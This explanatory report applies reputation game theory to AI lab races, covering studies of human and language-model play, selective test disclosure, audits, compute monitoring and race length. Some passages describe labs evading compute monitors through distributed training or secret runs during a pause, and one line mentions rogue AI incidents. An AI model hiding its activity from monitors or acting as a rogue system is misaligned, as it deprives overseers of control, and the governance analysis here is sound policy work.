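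In *Cooperation and Punishment*, Evans and Thomas (2000) studied common-interest games in which players value all rounds equally. They found that a small doubt about a player's type guarantees efficient cooperation only if the possible types include one that is prepared to punish as severely as it can, not just cooperative ones. This result is uncomfortable for AI, because a lab's most severe punishment may be to race at full speed.

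Reputations for toughness are less fragile. When a chain store fights, its challenger's best response is to stay out and earn zero, which is also the worst payoff the store can force on it. The challenger risks nothing worse by giving way, so a committed fighter's reputation works even against an equally patient opponent. Atakan and Ekmekci describe earlier work that establishes this for games with such strictly opposed interests. In theory, then, when only one side's type is in doubt, a patient lab gets a better guarantee from a reputation for fighting than from one for cooperating.

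### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people respond to a rival. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing technology companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. The table gives a participant's payoff for the round.

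| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

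These rules reward a small lead. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize and expects to earn about 99, even under the 90% maximum. If both always choose Unsafe under that maximum, each expects to earn about 7.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants with a 90% maximum did not choose Unsafe less often than those with a 60% maximum. Participants' risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Their test statistics indicate somewhat more Unsafe play in that group, although a caption in the paper states the opposite.

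The other findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The strongest predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's last move. When the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high. In another analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

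The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a company was ahead lowered its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

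Participants who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. Their odds of doing so were about 1.3 times as high in the simplest analysis and 1.2 times as high once it included the other features of the race, though the second result was only marginally significant. A rival could therefore have learned a little about someone's later conduct from their first move. All the variables together explained little of the variation between rounds.

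The analysis related participants' opening choices to their own later choices. It did not test whether an opponent's opening move still influenced participants after they had seen more recent moves, so it is not evidence about first impressions. The researchers also did not tell participants that some opponents might be committed types, or ask what they believed about their opponents. A participant who copied an Unsafe move may have concluded that the opponent was relentless, but may also have been retaliating or trying to keep up.

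To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that could play Always Safe, Always Unsafe, or copy the opponent's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Always Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%, copying after an Unsafe start did best at 60%, and copying after a Safe start did best at 90%. Copying after a Safe start is tit-for-tat, the strategy of the committed type in the 1982 model. In the simulation, however, strategies spread because they earn more, and no player forms a belief about an opponent's type.

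### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models each play the same two-player race against a copy of itself, and compared the models' first five rounds with the human data. They also used a statistical model to estimate which feature of the race best predicted each group's Unsafe choices. The table leaves out Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, whose share of Unsafe choices was in the same range as those of the other two Gemini models.

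| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Most useful predictor of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Race position |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| Humans | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it paid little attention to its opponent's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people but responded to similar information. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its choices therefore matched its copy's, but this doesn't show that it was responding to the copy. The human participants also varied far more than any single model.

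First moves differed sharply between models. Both copies chose Safe at the start of every Claude Opus 5 game that the researchers could classify, and of nearly every such Claude Sonnet 5 game. But because each model played against a copy of itself, a safe start by both sides shows only that the model makes the same choice in the same position. The study can't show whether one model would forgive an Unsafe start by a different one.

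A model's apparent type also depended heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Changing the executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An observer who inferred a fixed character from a model's play under one prompt could be badly wrong about its play under another.

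Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, but they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In other trials, some changes to the story around the game or the labels for the two actions shifted behaviour by as much as 34 points. The researchers therefore treat their results as exploratory and specific to the models and prompts they used.

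Neither experiment added players committed to a fixed strategy, so neither tests the reputation models directly. A direct test could borrow Camerer and Weigelt's lending design. The experimenters would tell participants that one opponent in ten is a program that always races, or a program that always matches its rival, and vary that proportion. If participants were protecting their reputations, they should imitate the program early in the race and stop near a known final round.

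## What can outsiders learn from what a developer lets them see?

In the trust game, everyone found out at the end of each round whether the developer had tested its model carefully. Real customers mostly see results, such as whether the model caused an accident. Luck also affects those results, so they don't reliably show how careful the developer was.

In a hypothetical version of the game, a well-tested model gets through a round without an accident 90% of the time, and a badly tested one 60% of the time. Customers think there is a 25% chance that the developer is committed to careful testing, and they expect an opportunist to test badly. An accident-free round raises the developer's reputation to 33%, and an accident lowers it to 8%. Four accident-free rounds after the accident bring the reputation back above 25%, whereas a single lapse ended it permanently when customers could see conduct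 directly.

### A patient developer can still earn a good name

In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their guarantee to cases where others see a player's conduct only through noisy signals. Wolitzky explains that if a developer always takes care, there will very probably be only a limited number of rounds in which customers expect signals unlike those that care produces. That limit does not depend on the developer's patience, so a patient enough developer still earns close to its ideal payoff of $2 million a round.

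Noise makes a small doubt about the developer's type more valuable to the developer. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses a game with the same payoffs for the firm. If customers know that the firm is an opportunist, the most it can earn, in millions of dollars and however patient it is, is 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), where p is the chance of a good sign after high effort and q is the chance after low effort. If p is 90% and q is 60%, the maximum is about $1.67 million.

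Customers can keep a known opportunist careful only by using its model less after accidents. Cutting corners saves the developer $1 million and raises the chance of an accident by 30 percentage points, so each accident must cost it about $3.3 million in later business. Even a careful developer has an accident in one round in ten, which costs it an average of about $0.33 million a round. If customers think there is some chance that the developer is committed to being careful, a patient developer earns nearly $2 million in every equilibrium.

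The guarantee covers only conduct that outsiders can distinguish from the alternatives. A lab may keep a risky model from the public while its own researchers use it to speed up their work. Outsiders see the same delay whether or not the lab is careful internally, so the delay earns it no reputation for careful internal use. A rival that fears the lab's lead therefore has little reason to feel reassured by the delay.

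Noise weakens reputation more when a player has to choose its commitment. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might become a committed fighter by building capacity or signing contracts. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) gives the chain store a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan covering every town, and lets challengers occasionally misread the plan. Challengers then enter every town and the store never fights, as in Selten's original game.

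Commitment loses its value in Adolph and Wolfstetter's model because challengers work out which plan a bound incumbent would choose and treat any surprising announcement as a misreading. An incumbent that is not bound copies that plan until the last town where the plan calls for a fight. Challengers there know no more than they did at the start, so they enter. A bound incumbent would therefore do better to plan a concession in that town, and the same reasoning removes each earlier fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude plans that involve chance, and they acknowledge that allowing them might restore the value of commitment.

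### Why an opportunist's good name wears away

Cripps and colleagues proved that an opportunist cannot keep a reputation forever if outsiders see only noisy signs of its conduct.

1. The developer takes care for a long time, and customers come to expect more of the same.
2. Because careful developers also have accidents, confident customers put the next accident down to bad luck, and their expectations hardly change.
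3. An opportunist can then skip the testing in one round and lose almost nothing later, so it cuts corners now and then.
4. These lapses make its accidents slightly more frequent than a committed developer's. Over a long enough record customers detect the difference, and its reputation falls towards zero.

In equilibria where the developer's conduct depends only on its current reputation, customers can never be certain that an opportunist will take care in a given round. If they were certain, they would learn nothing about the developer's type from an accident, so the opportunist would gain nothing by taking care and would cut corners.

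An opportunist's reputation can wear away slowly. In the invented example, an opportunist that cuts corners in one round out of five has accidents 16% of the time, compared with 10% for a committed developer. The opportunist's reputation takes about 250 rounds, on average, to fall from 90% to 10%. If it cuts corners in one round out of twenty, the same fall takes more than 3,600 rounds.

This result is compatible with the 1992 guarantee because the guarantee concerns the developer's average payoff measured from the first round, and distant rounds carry little weight in that average. The result's importance for AI depends on what counts as a round. If a round is a major release and a lab makes four a year, 250 rounds take more than sixty years. If outsiders could see one sign a day of how a lab runs its internal systems, 250 rounds would take less than a year.

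### New leaders and new owners

A company's type can change when it gets a new chief executive, board or owner, as a government's can after an election. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing outsiders' uncertainty about types.

Wolitzky describes a 2012 model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which, each round, there is a small chance that the player's type is redrawn from the original probabilities. The guarantee then holds from any point in the game, because outsiders never become so sure of the type that new signs stop mattering. An accident after a long clean record might mean that careless managers have taken over, so it still harms the developer. The chance of a redraw can be tiny. If p0 is 1%, reducing that chance from one in a hundred to one in a thousand increases the shortfall from the ideal payoff by only about a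 quarter.

*Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept, and only a competent firm can make an effort. If types sometimes change, but not too often, and the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always makes an effort. If types change completely every round, customers can't learn anything about the firm's next type from its current results, so nobody makes an effort. If types never change, a competent firm with a long run of good results could stop making an effort without much harm to its reputation. Customers would foresee this, so steady effort is not an equilibrium.

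Companies can also sell their names. In the same model, competent newcomers buy middling reputations and improve them, while inept newcomers buy either poor reputations or excellent ones, which they run down. If AI companies behave similarly, customers should reassess a lab known for safety after a takeover, even if its products and policies stay the same.

A developer's incentive to invest in safety can also depend on the kind of news that reaches outsiders. In a 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, a firm's quality depends on its past investment, and customers learn about it from rare events. When the only news is a breakdown, which proves that quality is low, firms with good reputations keep investing because they have the most to lose. A firm with a poor reputation may stop investing and, once it has a breakdown, never start again. When the only news is a breakthrough, which proves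 that quality is high, firms with the best reputations stop investing until their reputations decline. Safety news about AI is mostly about failures, so the model suggests that labs with good reputations will keep protecting them and labs with poor ones may give up. However, the model assumes that a high-quality firm never has a breakdown, which is unrealistic for AI.

### Delays and chosen test results

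A lab may delay a release out of caution, but it may also delay because its model is weak or because it lacks the computing power to serve customers. In the earlier hypothetical example, a lab raised its reputation from 10% to 25% by delaying a risky model that everyone knew was ready. Suppose instead that half the time a lab has nothing it could release, and that outsiders can't tell when. An opportunist then delays two times out of three, and a delay raises the lab's reputation only to 14%.

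Evaluations, the tests that labs run on their models, have a similar weakness when the developer chooses which results to publish. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 90% chance of passing each test, a careless developer's model has a 60% chance, and outsiders initially think there is a 25% chance that the developer is careful. If the developer commits in advance to five tests and its model passes all five, outsiders should raise that estimate to 72%. If it runs ten tests and publishes five passes, outsiders who know this should raise their estimate only to 29%, because a careless developer would get at least five passes 83% of the time. Outsiders who don't know about the other five tests would wrongly raise it to 72%.

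### When fear of looking bad makes a good player act badly

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which a player's desire for a good reputation destroys all the gains from trade. In most reputation models, that desire makes the player behave better. In the paper's example, as presented in Wolitzky's lecture, a mechanic serves one motorist after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to make the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has made, but not whether the cars needed them.

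A run of engine replacements makes a mechanic look bad, and after enough of them motorists stop hiring him. A good mechanic one replacement short of that point would do a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine, because a tune-up proves he isn't a bad mechanic. Motorists foresee this and don't hire him, no matter how good they think he is. They therefore stop hiring one replacement earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the start.

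Suppose a motorist gains u from the right repair and loses w, which is larger than u, from the wrong one, and motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved himself good. Then no motorist ever hires the mechanic if his discount factor is above (u + w)/(2u + w). With u = 1 and w = 2, the cut-off is 0.75. Without the assumption that they always hire a proven mechanic, motorists may sometimes hire him, but the gains still shrink to zero as he becomes more patient. Adding a small chance that the mechanic always makes the right repair does not help unless that type is far more likely than the bad type.

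This model fits warnings about dangerous AI quite well. Suppose some labs always call their newest system alarming because the claim is good advertising. Outsiders see the warnings but cannot check the danger, so a careful lab that has already issued several warnings may keep quiet about a real danger to avoid being taken for one of those labs.

The fit is weaker for reports of incidents, because a careless lab would rather hide its incidents than report too many. A lab that discloses an incident can look worse than a silent one. Suppose half of all labs are careful and have an incident in 10% of rounds, and the other half are careless and have one in 40%. In each group, half the labs report every incident and half report none. A report then lowers outsiders' belief that the lab is careful from 50% to 20%, and silence raises it to 54%. Labs that report therefore have good reason to stop,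 even though outsiders are reasoning correctly.

If outsiders instead believed that only careful labs report incidents, they would take a report as proof that the lab was careful. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on which labs outsiders expect to be candid. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses in their model can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A regulator that will deal with a lab for years has a reason to reward candour that a one-time customer lacks.

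### How one firm's failure affects the others

Outsiders who cannot tell firms apart judge each one partly by the group. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1996) models a group's reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations. In the 1993 version, each member is honest, dishonest or opportunistic. Someone who deals with a member may or may not find out that the member has cheated before, and so also relies on the group's average conduct. If the group has a bad name, even members with clean records get less trust, and an opportunist gains little by staying honest.

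Tirole then considers a single period in which the temptation to cheat is unusually high. Members who cheat during it damage their records, which gives them more reason to keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but outsiders cannot tell them from older members and so distrust them too. If the distrust lasts long enough, the newcomers also cheat, and the group never recovers. A short crackdown does not reverse this, because the group needs a minimum number of clean periods to regain trust. Tirole calls this an example and does not claim that corruption always rises more easily than it falls.

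The Volkswagen scandal is good evidence that one firm's failure can harm others. In 2015 the company admitted that it had used software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimate that the scandal cut the annual US sales of the other German carmakers by 34.6% and the value buyers placed on their cars by an average of $2,057. Data on internet searches and Twitter posts supported their view that a loss of reputation caused these declines.

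The same could happen to AI developers, though nobody has measured it. A lab that tests carefully would then share the benefit with its rivals, and a lab that causes a disaster would harm them as well as itself. Each lab would have less reason to take care and more reason to distinguish itself from the others. An AI developer also cannot dismiss a rival, whereas Tirole notes that a firm can protect its name by dismissing employees who behave badly.

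Public alarm can also bring rules that cover a whole industry. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom acted in September amid concern over rogue AI incidents, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Such rules are weaker evidence of shared reputation than the car sales, because governments usually write rules for an industry even when they blame only one company.

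### Warnings between rival labs

A lab that finds evidence of danger may want its rivals to slow down too, but the rivals may suspect a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

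In the model, labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which fear of losing their place in the race leads them to set their thresholds for acting on risk so high that even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Selective disclosure can make this worse, because a lab that shares evidence chosen to make a danger look more severe can undermine trust in any evidence the labs share.

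A lab's warning is most credible when its rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, perhaps because the lab gains little from exaggerating if the rival will soon discover the truth. A lab with a long lead may be the first to see a new danger, but its rivals are the least able to check its warning. The lab could help them check by sharing its test methods or giving their researchers supervised access to the model. Either step might also help rivals catch up, so a lab that fears losing its lead would be reluctant to take it.

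Competitive motives also affect how the public hears such warnings, as the distrust of the labs' 2026 pledges to slow down illustrates.

### Audits, incident reports and monitoring of computing power

An honest developer benefits financially when outsiders have better signs of how careful it is. If an auditor passed a careful developer 95% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time, the most that a known opportunist could earn in the formula above would rise from $1.67 million to $1.92 million a round, and fewer careful developers would suffer because of bad luck. The entries in the table are inferences from the models.

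| Outside check | What it would help outsiders distinguish | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Required incident reports | Labs with few incidents from labs that hide them | Incidents that the lab fails to notice or decides not to count |
| Tests chosen in advance by outsiders | Good results from selected ones | Conduct that differs outside the test |
| Regular audits | Careful practice from good luck | Changes between audits |
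| Monitoring of computing power | A real pause from one that covers only public releases | Training spread over many small sites |

US states have moved first on reports and audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with laws in New York and Illinois and finds that all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

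Illinois went further by requiring independent third parties to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*). An audit of practices is more direct evidence of the conduct customers care about than a count of accidents.

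In September 2026 Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also covers federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals.

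Auditors have reputations too. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms. Companies usually choose and pay their accountants, and an AI auditor that depended on fees from a few labs might gain more from a reputation for leniency than from one for rigour. Having a regulator assign the auditors would remove much of this incentive.

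Monitoring computing power is at an earlier stage. It could show whether a lab that has promised to pause is still training large models, which outsiders cannot learn from release dates or published evaluations. But developers do not want to expose their models to inspectors. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together researchers working on ways to check AI development without unrestricted access to the developer's infrastructure or a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One approach is to repeat part of a computation to confirm what it was. Another uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

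Developers may also evade monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper on how much distributed training, which splits the work among separate sites, threatens attempts to govern AI through computing power. If inspectors watch only the largest data centres, a lab could appear to have paused while it trains a model across many smaller ones.

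## How does a short race limit reputation?

A chain store with one town left to defend gains nothing by fighting, and a lab that expects the race to end next month is in much the same position. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a challenger stays out only while b^n is below p0, where b is the challenger's payoff if the incumbent yields, n is the number of rounds left, and p0 is the initial probability that the incumbent is tough. The same condition gives the shortest race in which a reputation for toughness deters anyone.

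### How many rounds deterrence needs

Solving the condition for n gives n > log(p0)/log(b). The table shows the smallest whole number of rounds that satisfies it.

| Challenger's temptation (b) | p0 = 10% | p0 = 1% | p0 = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 459 | 688 |

A challenger with b = 0.9 gains nine times as much from entering unopposed as it loses in a fight, so it enters unless it thinks a fight is at least 90% likely. A fight that challengers thought 90% likely raises the incumbent's reputation by only a ninth, say from 10% to about 11%. When b is 0.5, the threshold is 50%, and a fight that challengers thought 50% likely doubles the reputation. An incumbent can therefore deter a strongly tempted rival only over a long run of encounters.

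If the race has twenty rounds, b is 0.9 and p0 is 10%, the first challenger enters and an opportunistic incumbent earns nothing on average. In a thirty-round race, the first nine challengers stay out, and the incumbent earns 18 if a is 2. Wolitzky points out that the final stretch in which deterrence fails is equally long however many rounds the game has, so extra rounds only lengthen the part in which deterrence works.

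Kreps and Wilson found that it makes no difference whether one rival has 22 chances to enter or 22 rivals have one each, as long as only the incumbent's type is uncertain. A lab that faces many start-ups in a year, all watching its behavior, therefore gets through its rounds faster than a lab with one competitor.

### Four rounds against eight

Tingley and Walter tested the effect of length in an experiment where some incumbents faced four challengers and others eight, and everyone knew the number in advance. They calculated that opportunists with eight challengers should always fight the first three, while those with four should sometimes concede from the start. Challengers should enter more often in the early rounds of the short game.

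In the first round, opportunistic incumbents in the long game fought 24 percentage points less often than those in the short game, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Entry differed as predicted only in the second and third rounds, when it was slightly higher in the short game.

In both games, opportunists who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more overall, because they earned more in later rounds, even when only three challengers remained. Each participant played the whole game four times, and opportunists in the long game learned to fight the first challenger more often. Even on the fourth play, they conceded to it about half the time. A lab goes through its race only once, so its leaders may behave more like participants playing for the first time.

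These results suggest that a short race weakens reputation less sharply than the formula implies, because many people don't reason backwards from the last round. But one in three incumbents in the test was a committed fighter, far more than the 1% or 0.1% in the table, and Tingley and Walter warn that findings about undergraduates may not apply to heads of state.

### When nobody knows which round is last

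AI developers have no agreed final round, but they face some chance that the race ends before the next one, which lowers d.

Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 now and can raise it by at most a in every later round, a gain worth ad/(1 − d) today. When d is below 1/(a + 1), this gain is less than 1, and Kreps and Wilson find that an opportunist concedes to the first challenger and challengers stay out only if p0 is above b. If d is above 1/a, deterring just the next challenger is worth more than the 1 lost by fighting, and the equilibrium works as before except that challengers randomise at different rates. Between the two thresholds, early challengers still stay out if enough rounds remain, but play near the end is more complicated.

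With a = 2, the thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. The table applies them to a hypothetical lab that would weight the next round at 0.95 if the race were sure to continue.

| Chance that the race ends before the next round | d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | Deterrence works as it does without discounting |
| 50% | 0.48 | Early challengers stay out if enough rounds could remain |
| 70% | 0.29 | An opportunist concedes to the first challenger |

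Reputation collapses in this example once the chance of an ending passes about 65%, or at a lower chance if rivals share the benefit of deterrence. In the earlier example of three labs sharing the gain from one lab's price cut, that lab's a is only 0.67. This raises the lower threshold to 0.6, and a 37% chance of an ending is then enough for reputation to collapse.

An uncertain ending can harm reputation less than a known deadline. A race with a 20% chance of ending each round lasts five rounds on average. If everyone knew that it would last exactly five, a challenger with b = 0.9 would enter at once. If nobody knows when it will end, and the number of rounds has no fixed limit, one equilibrium has the incumbent always fighting and challengers always staying out, because there is no last round from which to reason backwards. Other equilibria exist, so uncertainty makes deterrence possible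 but doesn't guarantee it.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence from language models, which played fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with prompts that showed the current round but never the total. They cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through to the last round. The paper contrasts this with trials in which people knew the length and cooperation broke down near the end. Because every game with the models hid the length, the result can't show how they would have played against a known deadline. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* can't show the effect of a known deadline either, because all its groups faced the same uncertain ending.

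### What counts as a round between AI developers

An event counts as a round only if others can see what a developer did and respond before it acts again. The entries below are inferences from that requirement.

| Possible round | What others see | What weakens it as a round |
|---|---|---|
| Training generation | The finished model, often months later | Rivals may have to choose their next run before they see the result of this one |
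| Release | Date, price and abilities | A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it |
| Safety report | The tests and safeguards that the lab describes | Careful and careless labs may publish similar reports |

Amodei revealed in an essay on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is very substantial when American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay may be large, but it gave rivals and customers only one new observation of Anthropic's conduct.

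The number of rounds left also depends on when people expect the race to end, and those expectations move quickly. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds that AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

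Suppose developers treat the arrival of such AI as the end of the race, though competition could well continue afterward. Suppose also that each lab trains a new generation every six months and releases something every month. These are the rounds left, counting from January 2027.

| Expected end of the race | Training generations | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 2 | 12 |
| End of 2028 | 4 | 24 |
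| End of 2036 | 20 | 120 |

With p0 at 10%, deterring a challenger with b = 0.5 takes four rounds. Four training generations are just enough, but if the race is expected to end a year earlier, only two remain and deterrence fails. Deterring a challenger with b = 0.9 takes 22 rounds, and even ten years of training generations would provide too few. Monthly releases would provide enough rounds if the race ran to the end of 2028, but only if each release tested whether the incumbent would fight.

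A short race also hurts a lab that wants a reputation for safety. In the trust game, customers who start with a 1% belief that the lab is committed may refuse to rely on the lab for up to six rounds. If a round is a training generation and only two remain, customers could refuse to rely on the lab until the race ends. The guarantee for labs that match each other's restraint is weaker still, since in the earlier example it applied only while more than 52 rounds remained.

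Talk about timelines can change conduct because beliefs about the time left matter. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) argue in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* that advertising the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence could speed up the race and reduce safety precautions. In the reputation models, a lab leader who convinces rivals that the race will end next year also gives them less reason to expect restraint from anyone who holds back only to protect a reputation. A joint slowdown would have the opposite effect because it would add rounds.

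### Near and distant supremacy

*To regulate or not*, a later version of Han and colleagues' paper, shows how the length of a race affects teams that match each other's conduct. Two teams compete to complete a fixed number of development steps and win a prize of 10,000. Following safety precautions costs a team 1 per step, and a team that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast. The teams also share a market worth 4 per step in proportion to their speed. A team that always skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

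Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The conditional strategy starts safe and then copies the other team's last move. The table gives the disaster risk above which each safe strategy is more likely to take over than always skipping precautions. These thresholds are calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming that nobody catches teams that cut corners.

| Race | Always safe | Conditionally safe |
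|---|---|---|
| Supremacy is near | 78% | 78% |
| Supremacy is distant | 64% | 25% |

Matching a rival's behavior makes no difference in a short race. The conditional team takes precautions in the first step, sees that its rival did not, and copies it from then on. By then it is already behind, and the reckless team wins the prize. In a long race, the prize matters little compared with the income from each step. The reckless team can exploit its rival only once. After that, both teams earn the same from the market, but in the model only the team that always skips precautions risks disaster.

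If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the teams are better off all being safe once the disaster risk is above 33%. In a near race, teams still develop recklessly at risks between 33% and 78%, which leaves them worse off than if all were safe. With five teams, the upper figure rises to 94%, because one reckless team is enough to win the race. These thresholds count only harm to the teams. An extension of the model lets a disaster hurt the other team as well, but not the public. A society that bears part of the damage would therefore want precautions at lower risks.

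A race is "near" when the prize per step is large compared with ordinary income, so a very large prize can make even a long race behave like a short one. In the paper, a race of 100 steps counts as near because the prize is worth 100 per step against a market of 4. The distant race has a million steps.

### Many small steps

Kreps and Wilson divide each round into K smaller ones, each with 1/K of the original stakes, which adds rounds without making the race longer. The ratios a and b stay the same, so the number of rounds needed for deterrence does too, but those rounds take up only 1/K as much time. As K grows, challengers stay out until almost the last instant.

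With p0 at 10% and b at 0.9, a one-year race with two training generations has only two rounds, too few to deter any challenger. If the incumbent and its challengers instead made a new decision every week, there would be 52 rounds, and challengers would stay out for the first 31. Shorter rounds also raise d. If the race has a 70% chance of ending within a six-month generation, it has about a 4.5% chance of ending in any one week, so d is about 0.95, far above the level at which reputation collapses.

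Kreps and Wilson worked out this idea for toughness, but it could also apply to restraint. Two labs might agree to expand their training in small steps, each checking the other before taking the next. A lab that cheated would gain only one step's lead before its rival responded. Weekly checks over one year would give 52 rounds, too few for the guarantee in the earlier example. With daily checks, the guarantee would cover the first 313 days.

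This works only if every step is visible, since 52 weekly decisions that outsiders can check only twice a year amount to two rounds. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, one of which would place evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. This would make more steps visible, because the evaluators could see decisions that never appear in a release.

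The lab must also be free to stop waiting at each step. If it decides in November to wait until January and cannot reverse the decision, outsiders learn nothing new about its type from weekly confirmations that it is still waiting. The temptation to defect must shrink along with the step. Losing a week of cooperation would not deter a rival that could take the whole prize with one secret training run.

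Small steps also need some doubt to work on. Without it, Selten's argument applies to 52 weekly rounds just as it does to two.

When both sides have reputations to protect, the length of the contest matters less. In Kreps and Wilson's war of attrition with very short rounds, halving the time makes everything happen twice as fast and halves what each side can win, but it leaves the chance of each outcome unchanged. In the earlier example, two labs with 100 weeks to fight were certain of each other's commitment with 10 weeks left. If they had 50 weeks, they would reach that point with 5 weeks left.

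## How do high stakes limit reputation?

Even with many rounds left, an opportunist will give up its reputation if it gains enough from a single betrayal. For a lab, a betrayal might mean releasing a model it had promised to hold back, or secretly training one during an agreed pause.

### The betrayal condition

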